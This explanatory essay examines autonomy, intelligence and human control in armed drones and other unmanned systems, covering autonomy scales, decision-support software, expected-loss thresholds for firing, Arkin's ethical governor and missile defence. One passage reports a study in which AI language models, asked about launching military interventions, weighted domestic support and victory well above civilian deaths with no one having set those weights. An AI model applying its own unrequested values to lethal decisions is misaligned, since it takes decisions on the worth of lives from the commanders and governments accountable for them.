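# Autonomy, intelligence and human control in unmanned systems

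## Unmanned vehicles and the decisions they take

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard. A remote pilot may control it, its own software may control it, or the two may share the work. Examples include surveillance drones, bomb-disposal robots, crewless boats and driverless cars. An unmanned system can still need many people to support it. The Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, reported in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by drones.

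Automation is the performance by a machine of a function that a person would otherwise perform, such as holding an aircraft at a steady height. Autonomy is the ability and permission of a system to carry out a stated function, under stated conditions, without human input at the time. A drone with software that could fire a missile is therefore not autonomous in that function if it lacks permission to fire. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals across varied and unfamiliar situations. Judgement means deciding what matters in a situation and what should be done about it, including when the instructions do not fit. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) count landmines among the weapons that fit the broad official definition of an autonomous weapon. A landmine has autonomy but no intelligence, because once someone has armed it, any sufficient weight sets it off,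 whether it is a soldier's or a child's.

Official usage is less consistent. The Defense Science Board called any capability autonomous if people had delegated it to the machine, and it traced the engineering use of the word to the spinning-ball governor that regulated steam engines. In the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), the service's chief scientist used "automation" for systems that can do only the specific actions they were designed for, and "autonomy" for systems that perform well under significant uncertainty, for long periods, with little or no communication. This second definition includes a good part of what is meant by intelligence. A buyer who hears that a drone is autonomous may therefore expect one that flies unattended or one that copes with surprises, which are very different products.

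### From sensing to action

A vehicle that runs under its own software repeats a four-step cycle, often many times a second. The first step is sensing, in which a satellite receiver returns a position, an inertial unit returns accelerations, and a camera returns a grid of brightness values.

Next, the software uses the measurements to estimate where the vehicle is and what is around it. Suppose a drone's software calculates from the last known position that the drone is 100 metres along its track, but the satellite receiver puts it at 110. If the software gives the receiver a weight of 0.7, its estimate is 107 metres (100 + 0.7 × 10). The software also estimates what objects are, by comparing the pixels with patterns from its training and returning a label with a score, such as "truck, 0.83".

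In planning, the software picks a path or action that serves the goal people have given it and stays within any limits they have set, such as a zone the vehicle must not enter. It then acts by sending commands to the motors, control surfaces or weapon release. The vehicle moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle starts again. Planning and acting both depend on the estimate made in the second step. If an enemy transmitter feeds the drone's receiver a false position, the software plots a course from the wrong starting point and the drone follows it precisely.

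The cycle can work with almost no understanding. In the late 1970s, engineers wrote a program for a remote-controlled arm that had to take a nut off a bolt. The gripper turned half a circle and pulled, and the program then made its only decision by comparing the resistance with a fixed threshold. A force above the threshold meant that the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back and turned again.

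Soldiers go through a similar cycle, which the American colonel John Boyd divided into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses Boyd's stages to show where decision-support systems fit, software that people often confuse with autonomous weapons. These systems find, rank or recommend options, including targets, and leave the action to people. They mostly serve the observing and orienting stages, though they can also rank courses of action for whoever decides.

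The "loop" in discussions of human control is this same cycle. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop the action once the system is running. Even in that last case, people have chosen the machine and its limits beforehand, which is why the Defense Science Board could write that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

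### One armed flight, function by function

Each of these phrases applies to a single action, and a flight involves many actions. According to the U.S. Air Force, remote pilots controlled most of its drones in 2015 by hand, from waypoint to waypoint, or through flight management computers. The following imagined strike flight is roughly of that kind, with somewhat more automation at take-off.

| Function | Who or what performs it |
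|---|---|
| Take-off | Software, on a pilot's command |
| Navigation | Software, along waypoints that the pilot entered |
| Search | A sensor operator, who points the camera and watches the video |
| Identification | The sensor operator, with analysts on the ground |
| Decision to attack | A commander, who authorises the strike; the pilot then fires |
| Final steering | Guidance in the missile, towards a laser spot that the operator holds on the target |
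| Abort | The operator, who can move the laser spot away from the target; separately, software flies the aircraft home if the radio link fails |

This drone has autonomy in navigation, while people make every decision about the attack. Now change one row at a time.

Whether the pilot or the aircraft handles take-off affects the cost of operating a drone, but not the attack it carries out. The Defense Science Board estimated that automating take-off and landing could cut the cost of operating the Predator, a large American drone, by 30%.

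If the take-off stays the same but software takes over the search, the software scans the video and draws a box around every vehicle it detects. This is decision support, and the operator still decides what to look at closely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes the general point that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Here, the operator used to watch the road and now checks the software's boxes, and she may never look closely at a vehicle the software missed.

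If the software also identifies objects, it might label one of the boxes "missile launcher". The commander still authorises the strike, so a human remains in the loop by any definition, but her approval may now depend on a label whose origin she does not have time to inspect.

In another arrangement, only the final steering is automated. The operator still picks the target, but software on the missile locks on to its image and steers the last stretch without help. Engineers call this terminal guidance, and it is attractive where an enemy jams radio links. If the link is down, though, nobody can call the missile off when a bus pulls up beside the target, so automating the steering has also removed the ability to abort. A change in one row of the table can therefore affect another.

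The last change is to the decision to attack. The software compares the camera image with a list of permitted targets and fires on a match unless the operator presses a button within ten seconds. The operator is then on the loop, and would be out of the loop if the button were removed. Both versions are autonomous weapons under the US definition, which Lundgren and Wood treat as standard, because each can select and engage a target without further human intervention once activated.

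One drone may take off, navigate, search and land by itself but fire only with a person's approval. A pilot may fly another by hand to the battlefield, where it releases a weapon that selects its own target. The first drone has more autonomous functions, but only the second uses an autonomous weapon. Ranking the drones by their number of autonomous functions is therefore misleading, because target selection matters far more than the other functions.

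### Scales of autonomy, and the case against them

Engineers have tried for decades to sum up such arrangements in a single number. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it suggests one of them, and at level 4 it selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer carries out the action if the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person beforehand and acts unless she stops it. From level 7 upward the computer does the whole job. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only if its program determines that the person should know. At level 10 the computer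 also decides whether to do the job at all.

Level 5 has a human in the loop, and level 6 has a human on the loop. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person is told after the event. That distinction is useful to someone designing a control panel, but it is little help in working out who made the decision.

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, gives road vehicles their own scale of six levels. Level 0 has no driving automation. At Level 1 (driver assistance) the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 (partial automation) both, while the driver supervises. At Level 3 (conditional automation) the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 (high automation) no person has to take over as long as the vehicle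 stays within its operating conditions, meaning the places, weather and traffic for which its makers designed and tested the system. Level 5 (full automation) removes that restriction. SAE International's earlier chart *Automated driving* puts the main division between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system.

SAE International assigns a level to the driving feature that is engaged, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the next street. The level reflects the roles that the design assigns to the driver and the machine, regardless of what either is actually doing. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The scale excludes automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment, so a Level 0 car may brake hard without anyone's approval to avoid killing a pedestrian.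 The scale measures how much of the sustained driving a machine does, not how important each decision is.

The Defense Science Board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". It objected that they focus on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. It also noted that a mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous and each with its own division of labour, so a system can be at several levels at once. In the covering memorandum, the panel's co-chairs added that such schemes "incorrectly imply that there are discrete levels of intelligence for autonomous systems". Engineering practice therefore already involved some confusion between acting alone and being intelligent, years before the current arguments about drones.

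The Board recommended that the Defense Department stop using levels of autonomy. It said designers should instead specify which functions people perform and which the computer performs, in each phase and at each level of command, and state the trade-offs. One trade-off is between precision and resilience. Software tuned to the situations its designers expected performs better in those situations but may fail in others.

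The Board did not oppose autonomy, and it thought the armed forces were neglecting proven functions, including automated take-off and landing, waypoint navigation and automatic return to base when a link fails. It did not blame Sheridan either. He had offered terms for describing how a person and a computer were interacting at a given moment, and planners had turned them into a series of stages for whole vehicles to advance through. By 2000, in the paper with Parasuraman and Wickens, Sheridan was asking which functions to automate and how far to automate each. In 2015 the Air Force's chief scientist still used levels, but applied them to functions, and expected control of a task to pass back and forth between airman and machine during a mission.

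The Board's criticism applies to rating a whole machine with a single number, and much less to assigning a level to one function at one time. The Board also claims that thinking in levels leads to brittle designs, but this is expert judgement based on what its members saw in military programmes, rather than a measurement.

### "Autonomy is not intelligence"

Vito Tomasi, managing director of the British arm of the drone maker Quantum Systems, argued in Business Reporter's *Autonomy is not intelligence* that people mistake a drone's ability to operate alone for an ability to understand. Quantum Systems sponsored the article, which also ran on the website of The Independent, a British newspaper, under a notice that Business Reporter was solely responsible for the contents and that Quantum Systems was its client. EIN Presswire's press release *For the best outcomes...* (2026) publicised the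 article on 26 February 2026.

Quantum Systems sells drones and the intelligence they gather from the air. Defence Connect's *Quantum Systems announces autonomy, UAV expansion into United Kingdom* reports that the company planned to invest more than £50 million in Britain over five years and appointed Tomasi, a former Royal Marines officer, to drive its growth there. The company benefits if buyers believe that a drone's value lies in what it helps people see. Robert Merryweather of BAE Systems, a much larger arms maker, makes a similar case in *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box*. He tells a story about a team of drones that finds a target, plans the strike and then stops, because someone else must make the next decision. Both men may be right, but they have products to sell, so the claim needs support from independent sources.

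Even if that claim is true, it does not settle who should decide. There are three main positions. The first is that a person should make every consequential decision as it arises, because only people can judge a situation that nobody foresaw. The second is that machines should take over any decision they demonstrably make better than people do, including the use of force. The third is that people should set firm limits in advance on where, when, for how long and against what a machine may act, and then let it act within them without further approval.

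## The case that acting alone is not judging

The argument for keeping a person at every consequential decision starts from weapons that have acted alone for generations. A homing torpedo has barely more intelligence than a landmine. Some torpedoes of the Second World War compared the sound reaching microphones on either side of the nose and turned towards the louder side. Nobody could call them back after launch, so in steering to a target they had as much autonomy as any modern drone. Allied ships towed noisemakers behind them, which the torpedoes chased. In his Business Reporter article, Tomasi also cites automated air defences and fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves after launch, as old examples of autonomy.

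The reverse case, intelligence without autonomy, is newer. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, through simulated nuclear crises and reports sophisticated reasoning. None of those models could launch anything, because their choices took effect only inside the simulation. Connecting such a model to a weapon and giving it permission to fire would give it autonomy over that weapon without making it more intelligent.

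Autonomy and intelligence can therefore vary separately. An hour of unattended flight does not show whether a drone could tell a fighter from a farmer. A machine could still have both abilities, but finding out requires examining the particular machine and task.

### From skill to expertise

Some tasks demand much more judgement than others. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, ranked them in four levels: skill, rule, knowledge and expertise. She based the ranking on a classification of human behaviour that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1983.

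Skill is fast, practised adjustment. A drone works at this level when it moves its control surfaces to hold its height in a gust. Its software uses a feedback loop, which measures the gap between the actual and intended height and moves the controls to shrink it. These tasks are the easiest to automate if the sensors are good.

Rules cover situations that somebody foresaw. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, can land itself if it loses its radio link, because engineers wrote the procedure beforehand. Human pilots also follow rules when a warning light comes on and they consult the manual.

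A pilot needs knowledge when no procedure fits. Cummings gives the example of the airliner that lost both engines to birds over New York in 2009. The captain had to picture the state of the aircraft and its surroundings, and weigh the nearby airports against the Hudson River. He chose the river, and everyone survived. A drone that loses power over a town with no open field in reach poses the same kind of problem.

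Expertise adds judgement and intuition to knowledge, which lets a person assess a situation quickly without comparing every option. Cummings says weapons release calls for expertise. A drone's task at this level might be to decide, from a few seconds of video, whether a man on a motorcycle is the one the commander is looking for and whether the missile would kill anyone else.

A task can require a higher level of reasoning when uncertainty rises. Finding a route mostly means following rules, and a drone at altitude can do this because its sensors are mature and there are few obstacles. A car in city traffic has less reliable sensors and far more obstacles, so the rules cover fewer of the situations it encounters. The Global Hawk's landing procedure works while the runway is clear. If a crowd has gathered on the runway, somebody has to recognize that the procedure is now dangerous and think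 of an alternative.

The same is true of attacks. Cummings thought a drone could plausibly hit a fixed target on a military base by itself, as many missiles already did, but that no drone in 2017 could confirm from live video that it had found a specific person and would kill nobody else. Both attacks are consequential, but the second involves more uncertainty. Her ladder therefore supports human control where uncertainty is high, but not necessarily wherever the stakes are high.

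Her practical advice followed the narrower claim. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she said that machines could take over tasks low on the ladder, but that people must be in the loop where uncertainty is likely. She also reported a small experiment in which supervising an army drone through a computer helped operators in normal conditions. In a simulated accident, the computer could slow them down, though they did no worse than under manual control. A person in the loop still faces the uncertainty and may need help to work through it.

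The ladder sorts tasks but does not show which levels machines can reach, and Cummings's 2017 assessment of that is dated. Cummings cited one image-recognition program that named objects correctly 15.8% of the time when choosing among about 22,000 categories, and others that reached 60–70% with 1,000 categories. Those results came from papers published in 2012 and 2014, and image-recognition software has improved greatly since.

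### Prediction and judgement

Even a fully autonomous machine would need to be given goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, make this point in economic terms by dividing a decision into parts. They define prediction as filling in missing information, about the present as well as the future, from the data at hand. Working out whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher therefore counts as prediction. They define judgement as deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. This is only part of what people usually mean by judgement, but it can be isolated and studied.

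Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper. When the price of something falls, people want more of whatever is used with it, as cheaper bread sells more butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheaper prediction to raise demand for good data and clear judgement, and they conclude that AI will make people more important in war. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), uses the same framework to sort military work by how much data is available and how hard the judgement is.

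| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay put targeting errors in the row for clear judgement. They have in mind a weapon with a well-defined goal but poor data, which fires on civilians or friendly troops because it has misidentified them. Everyone agrees that it should not have fired. The error is in the prediction, and better data would make such errors less likely. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about values applies to a different situation, in which people know how likely a mistake is and still have to decide whether to take the risk.

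*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) illustrates this with a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. The bank approves the payment if it knows it is genuine and refuses it if it knows it is fraudulent. If the bank is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer or to pay a thief. Fraud-detection software estimates the chance of fraud, and people have to work out how bad each mistake would be.

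### Whether to fire at 90%

A strike can have the same structure. Suppose software gives a probability *p* that a vehicle is a missile launcher and 1 − *p* that it is a civilian truck. Let *W* be the loss from striking a civilian truck and *M* the loss from letting a launcher go. Assume that a correct choice has zero loss.

If the commander attacks, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*, the chance of a civilian truck multiplied by the cost of hitting it. If she holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Attacking is the better choice when

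(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *M*, which rearranges to *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If striking a civilian is four times as bad as missing a launcher, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80, so the rule favours attack when *p* = 0.90. In units of *M*, the expected loss is 0.4 for attacking and 0.9 for holding fire. If striking a civilian is twenty times as bad, the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 0.95, and the rule favours holding fire at the same *p*. The expected loss from attacking is then 2.0, while the expected loss from holding fire is still 0.9.

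The image and the score are the same in both cases. Only the relative harm of the two possible errors has changed, and the classifier, the software that produced the score, cannot determine it. Another million training images might make the 0.90 more accurate, but they would not show how much worse it is to kill a driver than to lose a launcher.

The rule treats the score of 0.90 as a true probability, which it is only if about nine in ten vehicles with that score are launchers. This often fails in conditions unlike those of the training. The rule also allows only two choices, attacking or holding fire, when a commander can often wait. Suppose that another minute of video would settle what the vehicle is, but with a one-in-three risk that a real launcher escapes. The expected loss from waiting is 0.90 × 1/3, or 0.3, which is lower than that from attacking or holding fire at either ratio.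 Somebody has to think of waiting, and Goldfarb and Lindsay count choosing which data to collect among the jobs that AI leaves to people.

The claim that better prediction makes judgement more valuable also has a weakness. At *p* = 0.99 the rule favours attack at both ratios, and at *p* = 0.50 it favours holding fire at both. The ratio decides the matter only when *p* falls between the two thresholds. If software could nearly always give an accurate score close to 0 or 1, people who prefer 4:1 and people who prefer 20:1 would rarely disagree about whether to attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay would answer that war rarely provides data good enough for that, and that an enemy who faces accurate software will change tactics until it is less accurate. This seems right for most fighting on land, but it depends on the data and the opponent, so it will hold better in some places than in others.

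### Tomasi's argument about overload

Tomasi's article in Business Reporter is mostly about what machines should do for the people who make decisions. A modern headquarters receives more video, maps, sensor readings and alerts at once than anyone can absorb. He argues that AI is good at filtering this material, picking out patterns and putting urgent items first, so that people understand the situation sooner and make fewer mistakes under pressure. Final responsibility stays with those people. He adds that in Ukraine, satellite signals routinely vanish, radio links fail and reports contradict one another. He thinks that taking people out of such a system often removes the part that copes with surprises.

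This is a case for decision-support systems, and it fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's division well, since the machine predicts and people judge. Tomasi appeals to experience in Ukraine and offers no measurements, but some exist for civilian work. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) discusses a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which call-centre staff with AI tools resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novice and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, and the most experienced hardly at all. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the software was as good as a skilled worker at predicting the best reply to a customer, and that judging how serious different mistakes would be mattered less because the stakes were low.

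By the same reasoning, software might help a new drone operator a great deal in spotting vehicles, but much less in deciding which to attack. However, a call centre is very different from a battlefield, where opponents may jam communications and disguise themselves.

Filtering also involves deciding what errors to accept, a point Tomasi does not discuss. Suppose that a drone's cameras pick up 1,000 possible vehicles in an hour and the software shows the operator only those that score above 0.6 as possible launchers. With a cut-off of 0.3, she would see more launchers and many more farm trucks. Whoever chose 0.6 decided how many missed launchers to accept so that she would have fewer vehicles to check. She still decides about every vehicle on her screen if she checks what the software shows her, but people often fail to do this. Tomasi's division of labour can still work, but only if the commander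 knows the cut-off and agrees to it.

### Programmed costs and general models

Anyone who can state a threshold as a ratio of 20:1 can also program it into a computer, which will then apply it the same way every time. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that when people can say precisely in advance which conditions call for which action, one judgement can govern many cases. The machines can then carry out the commander's decision without anyone else having to repeat it.

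The economic theory behind their work gives even less support to having a person involved in every decision. Agrawal and colleagues suggest in the 2019 paper that machines could handle common situations, where people have already learned what to do and can program it. Machines could also handle situations so rare and obscure that no useful prediction is possible, because the best course there is a safe default, which people can program too. A person adds most in between, where a situation is too rare for anyone to have worked out the answer but clear enough for a prediction to help. For an armed drone, the safe default might be to hold fire and fly home, in which case a baffling situation is not in itself a reason to have a person at the controls.

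General models, which are trained on a very wide range of material and can take on tasks they were not specifically built for, raise a further difficulty. The general models of 2026 solve unfamiliar problems that earlier ones could not, so Cummings's 2017 claim that data-driven algorithms "cannot generalize" and consider only the variables their designers had identified no longer describes the best systems. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. This works in favor of general models, because an objection to a classifier that can only label trucks may have little force against a model that can also discuss why a truck is there.

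A general model can also weigh outcomes, which a classifier cannot do. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans can exercise judgement, because AI could not work out what people value except through crude experiments in closed settings. Their model therefore cannot prove that judgement requires people. *The Prompt War* (2025) gives some evidence against the assumption. It asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether to launch a military intervention, and varied several features of the situation at once to find which affected the answer. Domestic support and the probability of victory mattered most. Civilian deaths, military deaths, economic shock and international condemnation mattered about half as much. The pattern was much the same across models and scenarios.

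Those figures are not a ratio of *W* to *M*, because how much a feature changes the answer depends partly on how widely the experiment varies it. A model may also answer a question about a hypothetical war differently from how it would act in a real one. But the experiment does show that a general model has its own weights, even if nobody asked for them.

Even scholars who separate prediction from judgement differ on how long judgement will remain a human task. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) imagine an island of millions of AI geniuses and still treat human judgement as scarce, but they allow that more sophisticated AI may change which forms of judgement remain scarce. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting but maintains that nobody can rely on it for judgement.

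Defenders of human decision can make three replies to this. The replies are worth considering separately because a technical advance that weakens one might not weaken the others.

**The most capable model may not be on board.** The largest models run on racks of processors in data centres, while a small drone runs on a battery and can spare only a few hundred grams. It has to carry a smaller, weaker model or consult a large one over a radio link that may fail. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes a representative of an AI developer who said the company offers its models only through the cloud so that nobody can build them directly into weapons or sensors. A link that can reach the data centre may also be able to reach a person, though a person will take longer to answer.

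This reply depends on today's technology and in part on the policy of a few companies. It will weaken as chips improve and engineers fit more ability into smaller models, and CIGI reports that defence start-ups are already trying to put such models into weapons. A related objection also depends on current technology. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls for a ban on using generative AI, the kind that composes text, images or instructions, to control any weapon, because it hallucinates, or presents false output as true. She would lift the ban once researchers can model and predict hallucinations.

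**Judging well does not give someone the authority to decide.** A retired general may judge a strike better than the captain on duty, but only the captain can order it. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe choosing a mission's goals and limits as a matter of political preference and moral value. If one government sets the ratio at 4:1 and another at 20:1, then at *p* = 0.90 the first attacks and the second does not, though both have calculated correctly. Even if a very capable model recommends 12:1, someone with the authority to decide still has to adopt that figure, and no commander chose the weights that *The Prompt War* found.

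Better technology does not weaken this reply. The reply shows that a person must set the ratio and answer for it, but it does not show that a person must approve every attack. People with authority delegate it all the time. A commander who tells a sergeant when to open fire, for example, does not approve each shot.

**A ratio fixed in advance may not fit the case.** Suppose a commander sets the ratio at 20:1 in the morning for a road that only soldiers use. By the afternoon, families are fleeing along it and the two governments have begun ceasefire talks. One wrong strike would now do far more damage than she assumed, but the software still fires at any score above 0.95. An enemy can cause such changes deliberately. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents of AI-equipped forces to present them with more controversial and morally difficult targets.

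Sometimes the formula omits a cost because nobody thought to include it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) refers to a well-known puzzle in the ethics of war, the "naked soldier". A rifleman has an enemy in his sights, sees that the man is bathing, and finds that he does not want to shoot. The identification is certain and the rules permit the shot. The formula has no term for his reluctance, so its output would be to fire. The paper argues that armed forces have rules for everything but still need experience and practical wisdom to interpret them rightly, and that AI systems cannot have such insight. The claim about AI is much harder to establish, and the argument about fixed costs does not need it, because a person can fix the wrong cost in advance as easily as a machine can apply it.

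Better technology could weaken this reply but would not refute it. A more capable model might detect the families on the road and raise the ratio by itself. It would then be deciding what civilian lives are worth in a situation its commander had not considered, which raises the question of authority again. A person making the decision has that authority, but she can use it well only if she knows the situation has changed. With only ten seconds, a box on a screen and a score of 0.96, she is no more likely than the software to find out about the ceasefire talks.

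## The case for letting machines decide more

Supporters of letting machines decide more start from the fact that soldiers and sailors in war are often frightened, exhausted or angry, and misread what they see. Defences of human control tend to assume a commander who is rested, well informed and free to think. If a machine would kill fewer people by mistake than a person in the same position, supporters want the machine to decide.

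Supporters of letting machines decide more do not have to claim that the machines are intelligent. In *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2017) notes that the philosopher's idea of autonomy includes moral agency and free will, but his case requires neither. A pocket calculator multiplies better than an accountant without understanding money, and a narrow system could likewise do one military task better than a person without understanding war. Supporters can therefore accept that autonomy is not intelligence and still argue that the decision should go to whichever of the two, person or machine, makes fewer and less serious errors at the task.

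### Soldiers without fear

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It feels no anger or desire for revenge. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than a person could. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin links this tendency to the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

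The point about self-preservation follows from the earlier formula, in which attacking is the better choice if *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*). If a car speeds towards a checkpoint, *W* is the loss from shooting an innocent driver and *M* is the loss from failing to stop a bomber. With soldiers at the barrier, the two losses might be equal, which would make the threshold 0.50. With only a robot there, a bomb would destroy a machine instead of killing soldiers. If *M* falls to a tenth of *W* as a result, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. An innocent driver is then much safer, although the software is no more accurate and nobody values his life any differently.

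Remote control has the same effect, however, because an operator thousands of miles away is not in danger. The checkpoint example therefore supports taking people off the battlefield, but not necessarily taking them out of the decision. Arkin replies that people who kill from far away can avoid thinking of their victims as human, and he cites press reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan.

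Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

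The survey supports the link between anger and bad conduct, but the mistreatment it counted was hitting or kicking people and needlessly damaging property. It does not show how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, which is the rate a robot would have to improve on.

Emotion can also hold people back. Arkin cites interviews from the Second World War in which only 15% of the men had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. He takes this to mean that soldiers lacked "offensive spirit". If the figure is right, their reluctance also spared many lives, and a robot would not share it. Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, reply in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that human virtue in war is a means of protecting people, so a machine that protected civilians better without compassion would be an improvement. This is a good reply where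 civilians are concerned, but it does not cover the bathing enemy in the last section. The rules allowed the rifleman to kill him, and his death would not be counted as a civilian casualty.

### A check before the trigger

Arkin and his colleagues also designed a mechanism, the "ethical governor", which they named after the steam-engine governor. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the controls that carry it out. When the software proposes an attack, the governor applies four tests:

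1. Is the system certain enough about what the target is? People set the required certainty before the mission.
2. Does any prohibition apply? Some come from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and others from the orders for that mission, such as a boundary. One is enough to block the attack.
3. Do the orders require an attack on this kind of target? If not, the system holds fire.
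4. Is there a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target without excessive harm to others? A table states how much harm is acceptable for targets at each of five levels of military importance.

If an attack fails the tests, the governor blocks it and reports the reason to the operator.

The designers tested a prototype of the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy troops gathered in a cemetery. The governor treated the cemetery as protected cultural property and blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release points from which the bomb would damage either building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi. The software found the release point, but its designers had written the table that made those deaths acceptable, using made-up values for the demonstration.

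The designers assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately. On a real street, the software would have to distinguish a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, detect that a man had surrendered or was too badly wounded to fight, recognise a hospital missing from its map, and estimate how many people were indoors within range of the blast. It would also have to estimate how likely each of these findings was to be wrong. A rule against bombing hospitals is easy to write, but it does nothing if the system has classified the hospital as a barracks with high confidence. Arkin acknowledged that telling combatants from noncombatants was one of the "daunting problems" that remained, along with translating the law into a form that machines could use.

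His defenders can answer that soldiers also need to identify a target correctly before they can apply a rule. A check that can only block attacks also makes a given weapon safer, as long as nobody gives the weapon harder missions because it has the check.

Anderson and Waxman suggest making the perceptual task easier. If a weapon detects any human within a set distance of the target, a hard rule could stop it from firing or require a person's approval first. The software would have to detect whether anyone is there, which is simpler than identifying them. This rule is stricter than the law, so it would prevent some lawful attacks. An enemy could also protect a launcher by standing a prisoner next to it. The rule also fails if the sensors miss somebody.

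### When there is no time to ask

Missile defence is the clearest case of machines already deciding. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships that automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages incoming missiles. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a Phalanx shot down a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement about a mile from the destroyer USS Gravely. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that mile in just over five seconds.

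In that time a sailor would have to notice the warning, understand it, decide and press a button, and the gun would still have to hit the missile. Several missiles may arrive together. Anderson and Waxman point out that people are too slow for this, so navies have long let ships' defences target missiles automatically while the crew monitors the system. They compare these defences to the Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome, which protect bases and cities. If a person had to approve every shot, the approval would often come too late to stop the missile.

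The obvious objection is that missile defence is an unusually easy setting for autonomy. Very few things other than weapons fly towards a warship at 300 metres a second, and there are usually few civilians nearby. On a crowded street, a machine may decide quickly but wrongly. Anderson and Waxman largely agree. They expect early autonomous weapons to be used against other machines or in places with few civilians, such as the deep sea, and they object to critics who begin with the hardest case, infantry fighting in a city. The argument from speed therefore supports autonomy strongly in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

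Even the easier tasks can go wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures (CNAS, 2017).

The software is changing as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that Patriot and Aegis, the defence system on many American warships, run on fixed if-then instructions, so engineers can trace why an input led to an output. Machine-learning systems learn from examples and are hard to predict in conditions unlike their training. Decades of experience with the older systems therefore provides little evidence of how reliable the newer ones will be. Supporters can still cite the older record to show that armed forces can confine a lethal machine to a narrow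 job, but new software would need its own tests.

Speed may sometimes protect civilians too. The less time passes between identifying a target and hitting it, the less chance there is that a bus will pull up beside it. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, give the example of Libya in 2011, where NATO asked the United States for drones because its crewed jets were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to target vehicles accurately among civilians. But people controlled those drones' weapons, so the example mainly shows the value of aircraft that can stay overhead longer.

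### Gradual rules or a ban

In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, including their development. It argued that such weapons appeared unable to follow the laws of war. Anderson and Waxman responded that nobody could know this about all future machines, and that a ban was the wrong approach in any case.

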